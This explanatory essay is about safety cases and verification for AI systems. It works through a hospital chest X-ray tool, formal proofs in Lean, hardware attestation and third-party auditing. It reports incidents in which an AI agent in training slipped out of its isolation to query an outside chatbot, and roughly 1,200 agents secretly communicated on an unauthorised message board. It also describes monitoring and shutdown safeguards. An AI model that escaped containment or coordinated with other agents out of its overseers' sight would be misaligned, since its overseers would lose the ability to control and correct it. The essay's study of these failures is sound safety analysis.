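| Accuracy: the error rate is below the limit for images like those in the trial | Two errors in 19,400 cleared images | The radiologists noticed the disease in wrongly cleared images |
| Patient mix: the images that the tool clears in use will be like those in the trial | Tests of a filter that sends children's X-rays and bedside scans to a radiologist | Staff label the images correctly |
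| Fallback: a radiologist promptly reads every image that the tool does not clear | Waiting times from a rehearsal with the tool switched off | Extra radiologists are available at short notice |
| Monitoring: the hospital will notice if the tool gets worse, and will stop using it | Daily counts of each kind of image, and rechecks of a random sample | A named manager is willing to switch the tool off |

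The fallback is hard to arrange because stopping a system can itself cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that this can happen when a robot stops suddenly while carrying a load or keeping its balance. The X-ray tool is easier to stop, but it was bought because the hospital had too few radiologists. Switching it off would return about 50 images a day to the worklist, and patients with cancer might wait longer behind them.

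The hospital also has to explain why these four sub-claims are enough. The sub-claims about accuracy and patient mix together imply that the error rate starts below the limit. Monitoring should reveal any later rise, and the fallback protects patients whose images the tool does not clear. A critic can test this reasoning by looking for a case where all four sub-claims are true but the top claim is false. This could happen if the developer replaced the software overnight. The trial would no longer describe the tool in use, and the rechecks might take months to reveal a higher error rate. The hospital therefore needs a fifth sub-claim, that nobody can change the software without its permission.

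### Two attacks on the case

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it.

The radiologists in the trial knew the tool had cleared every image they were reading, so they may have looked less carefully. This is an undercutting defeater for the accuracy claim because it weakens the hospital's reason for believing the claim without showing that the tool makes more errors than the hospital thinks.

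The hospital can answer this if it planned ahead. Suppose that, without telling the radiologists, it had mixed in 100 X-rays that the tool had wrongly cleared at other hospitals, and the radiologists recognised disease in 90 of them. They probably also missed about a tenth of the tool's errors in the trial, so the hospital should divide its upper bound by 0.9, which gives 0.00036, still below the limit. The claim would hold as long as the radiologists caught at least 82% of the errors. If they had caught only 70%, the bound would be 0.00046, and the hospital would have to test more X-rays or admit that it had not shown the tool to be good enough.

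A radiologist reviews the two errors and finds a rebutting defeater. Both patients had previously had part of a lung removed. Only 400 of the 19,400 cleared images came from such patients, so the tool's error rate for them was 0.5%, more than twelve times the limit. Two errors are not many, but a real weakness is plausible because surgery changes how a chest looks on an X-ray.

The hospital has no good answer to this, so it has to narrow the claim. It excludes patients who have had lung surgery and sends their X-rays to a radiologist. The other 19,000 cleared images contain no errors, so the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.00016. But the hospital should keep using the higher figure, because it chose whom to exclude after seeing the errors, and removing the groups with errors would make almost any record look clean. The narrower claim also depends on a new assumption, that family doctors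 mention lung surgery when they refer a patient.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts found in published safety cases into types, which critics could use as a checklist when reviewing a case. The paper does not study whether the taxonomy helps the people who use it.

### Relying less on the AI

The accuracy claim is the hardest one to support without testing, because nobody can follow in detail how the tool tells a healthy chest from a diseased one. In their 2024 report on assuring AI, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this problem should shape the design of the whole system.

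An argument from test results is stronger when engineers also understand the system. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another n hours without one. If engineers have studied the system's design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without a failure likely.

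Even very strict requirements become manageable when engineers build confidence in stages. Only a few copies of a new system are running at first, so engineers might need confidence in just 100,000 hours of operation for the first year. With good prior understanding, 10,000 hours of testing could provide that confidence. Each year's experience then supports a claim about the next. Early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. The safety researcher Philip Koopman also criticises the method when the initial confidence comes only from tests.

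Engineers cannot get that initial 95% with machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby would rather assume that an AI component will sometimes go wrong and build the rest of the system to catch its errors or limit the damage.

One of their examples is a drone that AI flies within a fixed area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave the area, and an ordinary guidance system can take over and turn it back. If leaving the area is the only danger, the engineers barely need to know how the AI works, because the safety case depends on two systems they understand.

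A self-driving car is harder to guard in this way because the guard has to detect what is on the road, which usually requires AI. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications could have made the same mistake. Simple automatic braking avoids much of this difficulty, but not every accident is a collision with something in front of the car, and braking is not always the right response.

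The X-ray tool falls between these two examples. The hospital's filter can read a patient's age and the type of scan from the image file without any AI, and it does not have to be perfect. At the hospital where bedside scans made up 30% of cleared images, those scans raised the error rate to 0.0013. If a filter there let through one bedside scan in 50, the rate would fall to about 0.00023. But no simple program can check whether a lung is healthy, so the hospital still depends on the AI and the trial for that.

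Whether this is acceptable depends on the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak if it supports a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest at one in a million, and strong at one in a billion. The hospital's limit of one in 2,500 is close to the weak end, where testing can provide most of the evidence, but the same reliance on AI would be indefensible in an aircraft's flight controls.

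Engineers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some accidents happen although every component works as intended. A chest X-ray can look normal in someone who has lung cancer, so the tool might correctly clear the image of a patient with a persistent cough. If the family doctor takes the report as proof that nothing is wrong and stops looking, the patient is harmed. A safety case that covers only the software would omit this danger. The hospital could add a warning to every report and check what family doctors do after receiving it.

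### What confidence in a case means

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask writers of assurance cases to explain in ordinary language why a system has the properties they claim for it. Each step should be deductive where possible, so that the higher claim must be true if all the lower ones are. The writers then search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. They have finished when they can find no credible new information that would overturn the conclusion.

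This standard is demanding for any system that learns from examples, and the hospital is unlikely to meet it in full. The hospital can still record the remaining doubts and explain why it considers them tolerable. For example, it might accept that a few family doctors will forget to mention lung surgery, because few patients have had it.

According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby think that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. A reviewer has to judge the logic, the evidence and the remaining doubts separately. Good evidence is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A tool with a true error rate of one in 10,000 clearances would have about a 69% chance of making no more than two errors in the hospital's trial, but with a rate of one in 1,000, the chance would be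 less than one in a million. By contrast, radiologists' praise for the tool's clear layout is almost no evidence of its error rate, because they might praise the layout whether or not the tool was accurate.

The case also has to stay true after the hospital starts using the tool. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking minor claims during operation, because their failure can give early warning of problems with major ones. A self-driving car that often passes within a metre of pedestrians probably has a fault, even if it hasn't hit anyone. In the hospital, a bedside scan that gets past the filter would be a similar warning, even if the tool reads it correctly.

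### Safety cases at OpenAI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It expects them to be harder to write rigorously for frontier AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

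OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It includes safety cases and requires a model and its safeguards to pass a review before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company uses different safeguards at each stage.

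| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | The public | The model's own alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious accounts |

In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well and tries to contain it, which is roughly what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. After that, it relies more on the claim that training has made the model behave as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't yet assure that kind of claim to a high standard. But OpenAI cannot simply isolate a released model, because the public uses it. OpenAI's later safety cases therefore have to support a harder claim than its earlier ones, when far more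 people are exposed to the risk.

Several layers of safeguards can help when one fails. In September 2026, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Detecting a problem and stopping it are separate sub-claims, and only the first had good support. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

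An earlier incident shows how much one false assumption can weaken a safety argument. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large number of AI agents that it wrongly believed were isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

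Suppose a safety case relies on tests showing that a single agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way around some restriction. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about one would succeed, and the monitoring system would have one agent to deal with. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the other 1,199 how. The tests would still be accurate, but they would no longer support the safety case's conclusion. Repeating them on more isolated agents would not help. Someone would have to test separately whether the agents were isolated.

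### Putting a probability on an argument

A hospital board or a company's executives might reasonably want to know how likely a safety case is to be right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to answer this for part of a case about cyberattacks. The case's top claim was that releasing a model would not create an unacceptable cyber risk, because the model could not help attackers much. Developers can instead argue that their safeguards control a dangerous model, or that the model would not choose to do harm. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it gets weaker as models improve. By August 2026, there was concern that OpenAI's next model might reach the highest category of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

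Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster's method is. In the hospital's case, four in 10,000 is part of the claim, and the board also needs to know how far to trust the reasoning behind it.

The part of the case that they examined had seven components, all of which had to be true. If each has probability q and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is

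q⁷.

Being 95% sure of an argument with seven components requires being about 99.3% sure of each one. If the components are independent, multiplying the seven confidences of 0.993 gives about 0.95. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. A doubt of 0.7% about each component gives a total doubt of at most 4.9%, whether or not the components are independent.

The hospital's case has five sub-claims. If the board is 95% sure of each, adding up the five 5% doubts leaves it only 75% sure of the top claim. To be 95% sure of the top claim, it would have to be 99% sure of every sub-claim. It might reach 99% for the accuracy claim by extending the trial, but it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that a manager will switch off a popular tool. In a case with 100 sub-claims, the board would have to be about 99.95% sure of each.

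Barrett and colleagues think this level of confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events. They also note that their result applies to arguments in which every part has to hold. Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim would help, because if each had a 90% chance of being sound and they failed independently, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was sound. But both lines may rest on the same hidden assumption, such as that the agents being tested are isolated.

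Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They replace the experts with language models so that outsiders can repeat the process and check the estimates more easily. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, though, and several copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

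A developer could also raise its confidence figure by claiming less. It can be more confident that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing a major cyberattack than that the model poses no risk. This is a legitimate way to make a claim more honest, but a board that compared only confidence figures could prefer the more dangerous product. The aircraft and car industries have standards that specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI. Without one, developers had to decide for themselves when they had done enough.

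The calculation is still useful for finding weak points. If the board mostly doubts the manager who has to switch the tool off, another 10,000 test images would be a poor use of money. The hospital could instead set the tool to switch off automatically when errors in the rechecks reach a fixed limit.

### When the authors want to say yes

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. They may have confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A long document can also make a weak argument look thorough.

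In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces call safety cases "risk cases", so that people would look for risks rather than set out to prove safety.

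A new name alone would not change anyone's incentives, but Assurance 2.0 also makes the search for objections part of the work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes counter-cases, in which someone writes the best argument they can for the opposite conclusion. At the hospital, a radiologist could be assigned to argue that the tool will kill a patient within a year. That radiologist would have a reason to look up the medical histories of the two patients whose disease was missed, cases that the tool's supporters might have dismissed as bad luck.

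Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each could damage the case, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. Because work is one of the factors, a company in a hurry could resolve the easiest defeaters, report that it had dealt with most of the list, and postpone the one that would stop the release.

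Outside challenge can also fail. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. An adviser's approval adds no evidence if the adviser has not studied the case. OpenAI now gives four outside organisations access to assess its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One way to judge such arrangements is to see whether the assessors' objections ever make the company narrow a claim or delay a release.

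The hospital could let people judge its own case in the same way by publishing the defeaters that critics raised, its answer to each, and the earlier wording of any claim it had to narrow. Patients who have had lung surgery could then find out why a radiologist has to read their X-rays, and complain if no radiologist did.

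## Which claims can be checked without taking the developer's word?

Readers of the hospital's published safety case still have to take the hospital's word that radiologists read 19,400 images, but some claims can be checked without trusting the person who makes them. If a stranger tells you that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, you can multiply the two numbers yourself, which is easier than finding them.

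### A theorem that comes with its proof

AI systems can now supply this kind of evidence for much harder claims. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

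OpenAI's algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, takes time of roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

Dividing this by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore falls below any c you choose, and the hypothesis is false.

A reader could doubt that the algorithm is this fast, especially since an AI wrote the proof, so OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the AI.

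People can check a proof written in Lean without understanding it. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

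Such proofs used to take a great deal of human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking such a long proof can still take a lot of computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports running out of memory while trying to check Anthropic's 13 million lines and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

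### What the reader still has to trust

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. A second, independently written checker also accepted it, because Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

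Since October, Lean has come with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has its own proof that it will never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche still requires some trust, because the official kernel checked its proof, the proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. A false theorem would now have to get past several different programs, which is unlikely. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

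The reader also has to trust that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that was not the one intended. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

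OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT also differs from its paper. The proof has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n, so it establishes a slower running time (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). The slower time is still enough, because (log log n)² also grows more slowly than √(log n). The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct for this weaker bound (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Anthropic says of its own Lean proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says" (quoted in Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026).

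*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. A valid Lean proof therefore does not guarantee that the written one is valid. This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, as long as it states the theorem correctly.

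### From theorems to AI systems

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) called on AI developers to make claims that others can verify. In their terms, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence. They add that verifiable claims are only one part of trustworthy development.

Formal verification applies the idea of a checked proof to software. A proof can cover every input in a range, while testing covers only some of them. The filter that sends children's X-rays and bedside scans to a radiologist is a short, ordinary program, so an engineer could probably prove that no file labelled as either reaches the AI tool. AI has made such proofs easier to produce. Breitner began exploring a safer proof checker with Claude on 30 July, and Lean released the result, con-leche, in mid-October.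 Con-leche needs fewer computing steps than the official kernel, so the extra assurance did not make it slower.

A neural network is harder to verify because it has no readable rules, only a huge number of learned values. Researchers often settle for proving that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. Suppose a toy network flags an X-ray if one patch is more than 0.4 brighter than its surroundings, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one image the patch is at 0.80 and the surroundings are at 0.30. If each can shift by up to 0.02, the difference stays between 0.46 and 0.54, so the network will flag all of the infinitely many altered images.

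The calculation gets harder with more layers. Suppose the network doubles the difference and then subtracts it once. The result is the original difference, which is at least 0.46. But a verifier that computes the range of each part separately gets a minimum of 2 × 0.46 − 0.54 = 0.38, which is below 0.4, so it cannot complete the proof. To avoid this, it can track how the parts are related or split the problem into cases. Many artificial neurons are either on or off, so splitting on 300 neurons whose state is uncertain could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

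The cost of verification therefore depends mainly on the network and the property being checked. Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the competition still compared tools mainly on speed and the ability to handle large problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

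A proof of this kind covers only images very close to the original, and it does not show that the original answer was right. If the X-ray tool missed a tumour in the original image, the proof guarantees that the tool will also miss it in every altered copy the proof covers.

### Which program ran?

Even a perfect test of version 4.2 is little use if the developer's server is running something else. Hardware attestation lets a computer prove what software it has loaded:

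1. The hospital sends the server a new random number.
2. A secure chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
4. The hospital uses the manufacturer's public records to check the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the version it tested.

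The random number stops the server from replaying an old answer. If the program also signs its reports inside the protected part of the machine, the hospital can tie each report to version 4.2. This would support the claim in the hospital's safety case that nobody can change the software without the hospital's permission.

Attestation has little effect on speed on suitable hardware. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical chatbot queries by less than 7%. Security may be the larger problem, because the hospital now has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the developer the hospital wants to check has that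 access if it owns the server. The hospital would be safer running the server in its own building.

### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular output while keeping the model secret. The proof is mathematical, so the person checking it doesn't have to trust the chip that ran the model.

The method works because a calculation can be much easier to check than to repeat. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The hospital can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes only three million multiplications,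 and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

For this check, the hospital has to see the matrices, which the developer may want to hide. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's numbers without revealing them. The developer then has to pass random checks on the hidden numbers, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The hospital learns that the committed model produced the report, but nothing else about the model.

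The hospital still has to make sure that the developer committed to the right model. The developer could commit to a cheaper version and run a better one in the silent trial, so the hospital should demand proofs during the trial as well as afterwards.

Producing a proof takes far longer than producing the output. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. The model can do the calculation in a fraction of a second. Newer methods may be faster, and an X-ray classifier is usually much smaller than that language model.

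The hospital could also save money by asking for proofs of only a random sample of reports, chosen after it has received them all. If the developer used the wrong model for 5% of reports, checking 100 would have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

All three techniques could work perfectly and a patient could still come to harm.

| What the hospital has verified | What can still go wrong |
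|---|---|
| The filter never passes a file labelled as a bedside scan | Somebody labels a bedside scan as routine |
| Small changes in brightness never change the tool's answer | The tool's answer was wrong from the start |
| The server ran version 4.2 | Version 4.2 misses disease in patients who have had lung surgery |
| Version 4.2 produced this report | The X-ray belongs to another patient |

The 3-SAT algorithm is an extreme example of meeting a specification without being useful. Szeider calculates that it does no better than trying every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation still holds, because the hypothesis concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit. But a company that ordered a "provably subexponential" program to speed up its scheduling would get one that met the specification and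 made scheduling no faster.

An engineer might prove that a self-driving car never drives into a pedestrian's predicted path. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona never predicted her path correctly, so it could have met that specification and still hit her.

### Can AI come with a safety guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to an AI's effects on the outside world. It argues that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as systems that already have to meet strict standards, and that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI should have to show that it is safe. The proposed approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that, if the model is accurate, the AI meets the specification.

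A drone that has to stay inside a fenced area shows how this might work. It flies at 10 metres per second, needs half a second to react, and can then slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres.

According to the model, the drone will never cross the fence if it always starts to brake at least 15 metres away. But a strong wind from behind could halve its braking power, so that it needs 25 metres to stop. A drone that started to brake at 15 metres would then leave the area, even though the proof contained no mistake.

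The critic Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in 2024. He argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but the most worrying dangers from AI involve people, biology and other things too complicated to model accurately enough. Nobody can write down what every lung tumour looks like on an X-ray, let alone how society would react to a powerful AI system.

Supporters of the approach, including Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to its critics, answer that a model can be useful without being complete. It can cover a narrow task and allow for uncertainty. For example, the engineers could assume the worst wind they consider possible and have the drone brake 25 metres from the fence. They would lose ten metres of airspace around the edge, but the guarantee would hold in any wind no worse than the one they assumed.

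This reply works for the drone, because its engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them. They still need evidence that the wind will stay within the assumed range. If it exceeds that range on one flight in 10,000, the proof does not cover that flight. For the X-ray tool, a cautious model would have to treat almost any chest as possibly diseased, so the tool would clear nobody. AI that writes proofs quickly has made the verifier's part easier since 2024, but it does not provide the missing facts about tumours.

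### Is checking falling behind?

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them, a gap he calls "verification asymmetry". Taylor helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST and now runs Axiomatic AI, a company that works on verification. The company could gain from his proposed rules, under which federal agencies would require evidence of what was checked in the AI they buy, by what method and with what uncertainty.

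He contrasts mathematics, where anyone can download a proof and check it within minutes, with engineering, biotechnology and defence, where checking lags behind. His example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack, OpenAI took another five days to realise that the attack came from one of OpenAI's own tests.

One incident is not enough to show a trend, but the contrast between fields is convincing. Checking has kept up best where people can state a claim exactly. Even there, De Moura warns that Lean's current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. A faster proof checker would not help much with a claim such as "this tool is safe for our patients", because the slow part is finding out what happened to the patients.

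Taylor wants the government to test AI systems throughout their development, as chip factories measure each stage of production, and to publish some of the tests. In response to the worry that publishing tests would help people evade them, he points to cryptography, where experts attack published algorithms for years before governments rely on them. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train an AI model on published test questions, while an encryption algorithm does not change when someone publishes a test. The government could publish its methods and keep some of the test cases secret.

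## Who should check AI systems, and why believe the checkers?

Most patients could not judge the X-ray tool even if the government published every test it ran. A radiologist might be able to judge one product, but not every product in the hospital, so nearly everyone has to rely on somebody else's checks.

Developers and hospitals do much of this checking themselves, but they lose money if the results are bad. Third-party assessment, in which a body outside the developer examines a system or its developer, is meant to avoid that conflict of interest. Schneier thinks strangers need institutions such as this one, but patients then have to trust the assessor instead of the tool.

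The assessor is easier to judge, though. A journalist can often find out in a day who paid the assessor, what it examined and whether the developer could edit its report. Those facts help show whether the assessor could have found a fault and was free to report one, but they don't prove that it is right.

### What makes an assessor credible

The hospital could judge an assessor of its X-ray tool on six points.

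| Test | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | General management consultants | Radiologists, statisticians and software engineers |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer, which can pick another firm next year | A health authority, which assigns a firm and pays it from a fund |
| Access | A presentation and a list of scores | The software, the images, the records and the staff who built the tool |
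| Scope | Whether the developer has a testing procedure | How often the tool clears a diseased chest at this hospital |
| Freedom to publish | The developer approves the report | The assessor publishes it, and the developer can remove only patients' details |
| Consequences of a bad finding | The developer promises to consider it | The hospital stops using the tool until the developer fixes the fault |

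Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. He also warns that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer at the X-ray company could tell them in five minutes which test the team dropped last spring, while the documents might never record it.

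Scope is the easiest of the six to overlook. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only part of a system and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, an assessor could honestly certify that the X-ray company stores images securely, but a hurried hospital manager might remember only that the tool was "certified".

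### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that an assessor's terms change its findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there that could pollute heavily have to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Traditionally, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random. The experiment lasted two years. For the selected factories:

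- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

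The usual reports were almost worthless to anyone who relied on them. Out of every 100 factories, 93 passed the particulate test but only 41 complied. A factory that passed therefore had at most a 44% chance of complying (41/93), compared with 41% for a factory picked at random. If the new terms prevented 80% of these false passes, about 10 factories would pass wrongly instead of 52, and a factory that passed would have roughly an 80% chance of complying (41/51).

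Factories under the new terms also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. A standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another, so a fifth of one is a modest improvement. Honest reports mattered to the factories because the regulator could punish those that broke the limits.

Duflo and colleagues changed several terms at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they might work best together. Suppose an auditor can expect £200,000 in future fees if it passes a dangerous X-ray tool, and would lose £1 million of other business if someone exposed the false report. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 20% (200,000/1,000,000). If a central fund assigns and pays the auditors, a false pass brings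 in no extra fees, and even occasional back-checks make honesty the better choice, unless the developer offers a bribe.

A health authority could check an auditor of the X-ray tool by hiding ten diseased X-rays among the images, as the hospital did to test its own radiologists. An auditor who reads every image and recognises disease nine times out of ten would find six or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, while an equally skilled auditor who secretly skips half the images would do so about 90% of the time.

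Evaluations of frontier AI are harder to back-check than measurements of chimney emissions. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. This makes the Gujarat result more worrying for AI, because auditors there misreported a number that anyone with the equipment could check.

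### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
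2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that hears from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

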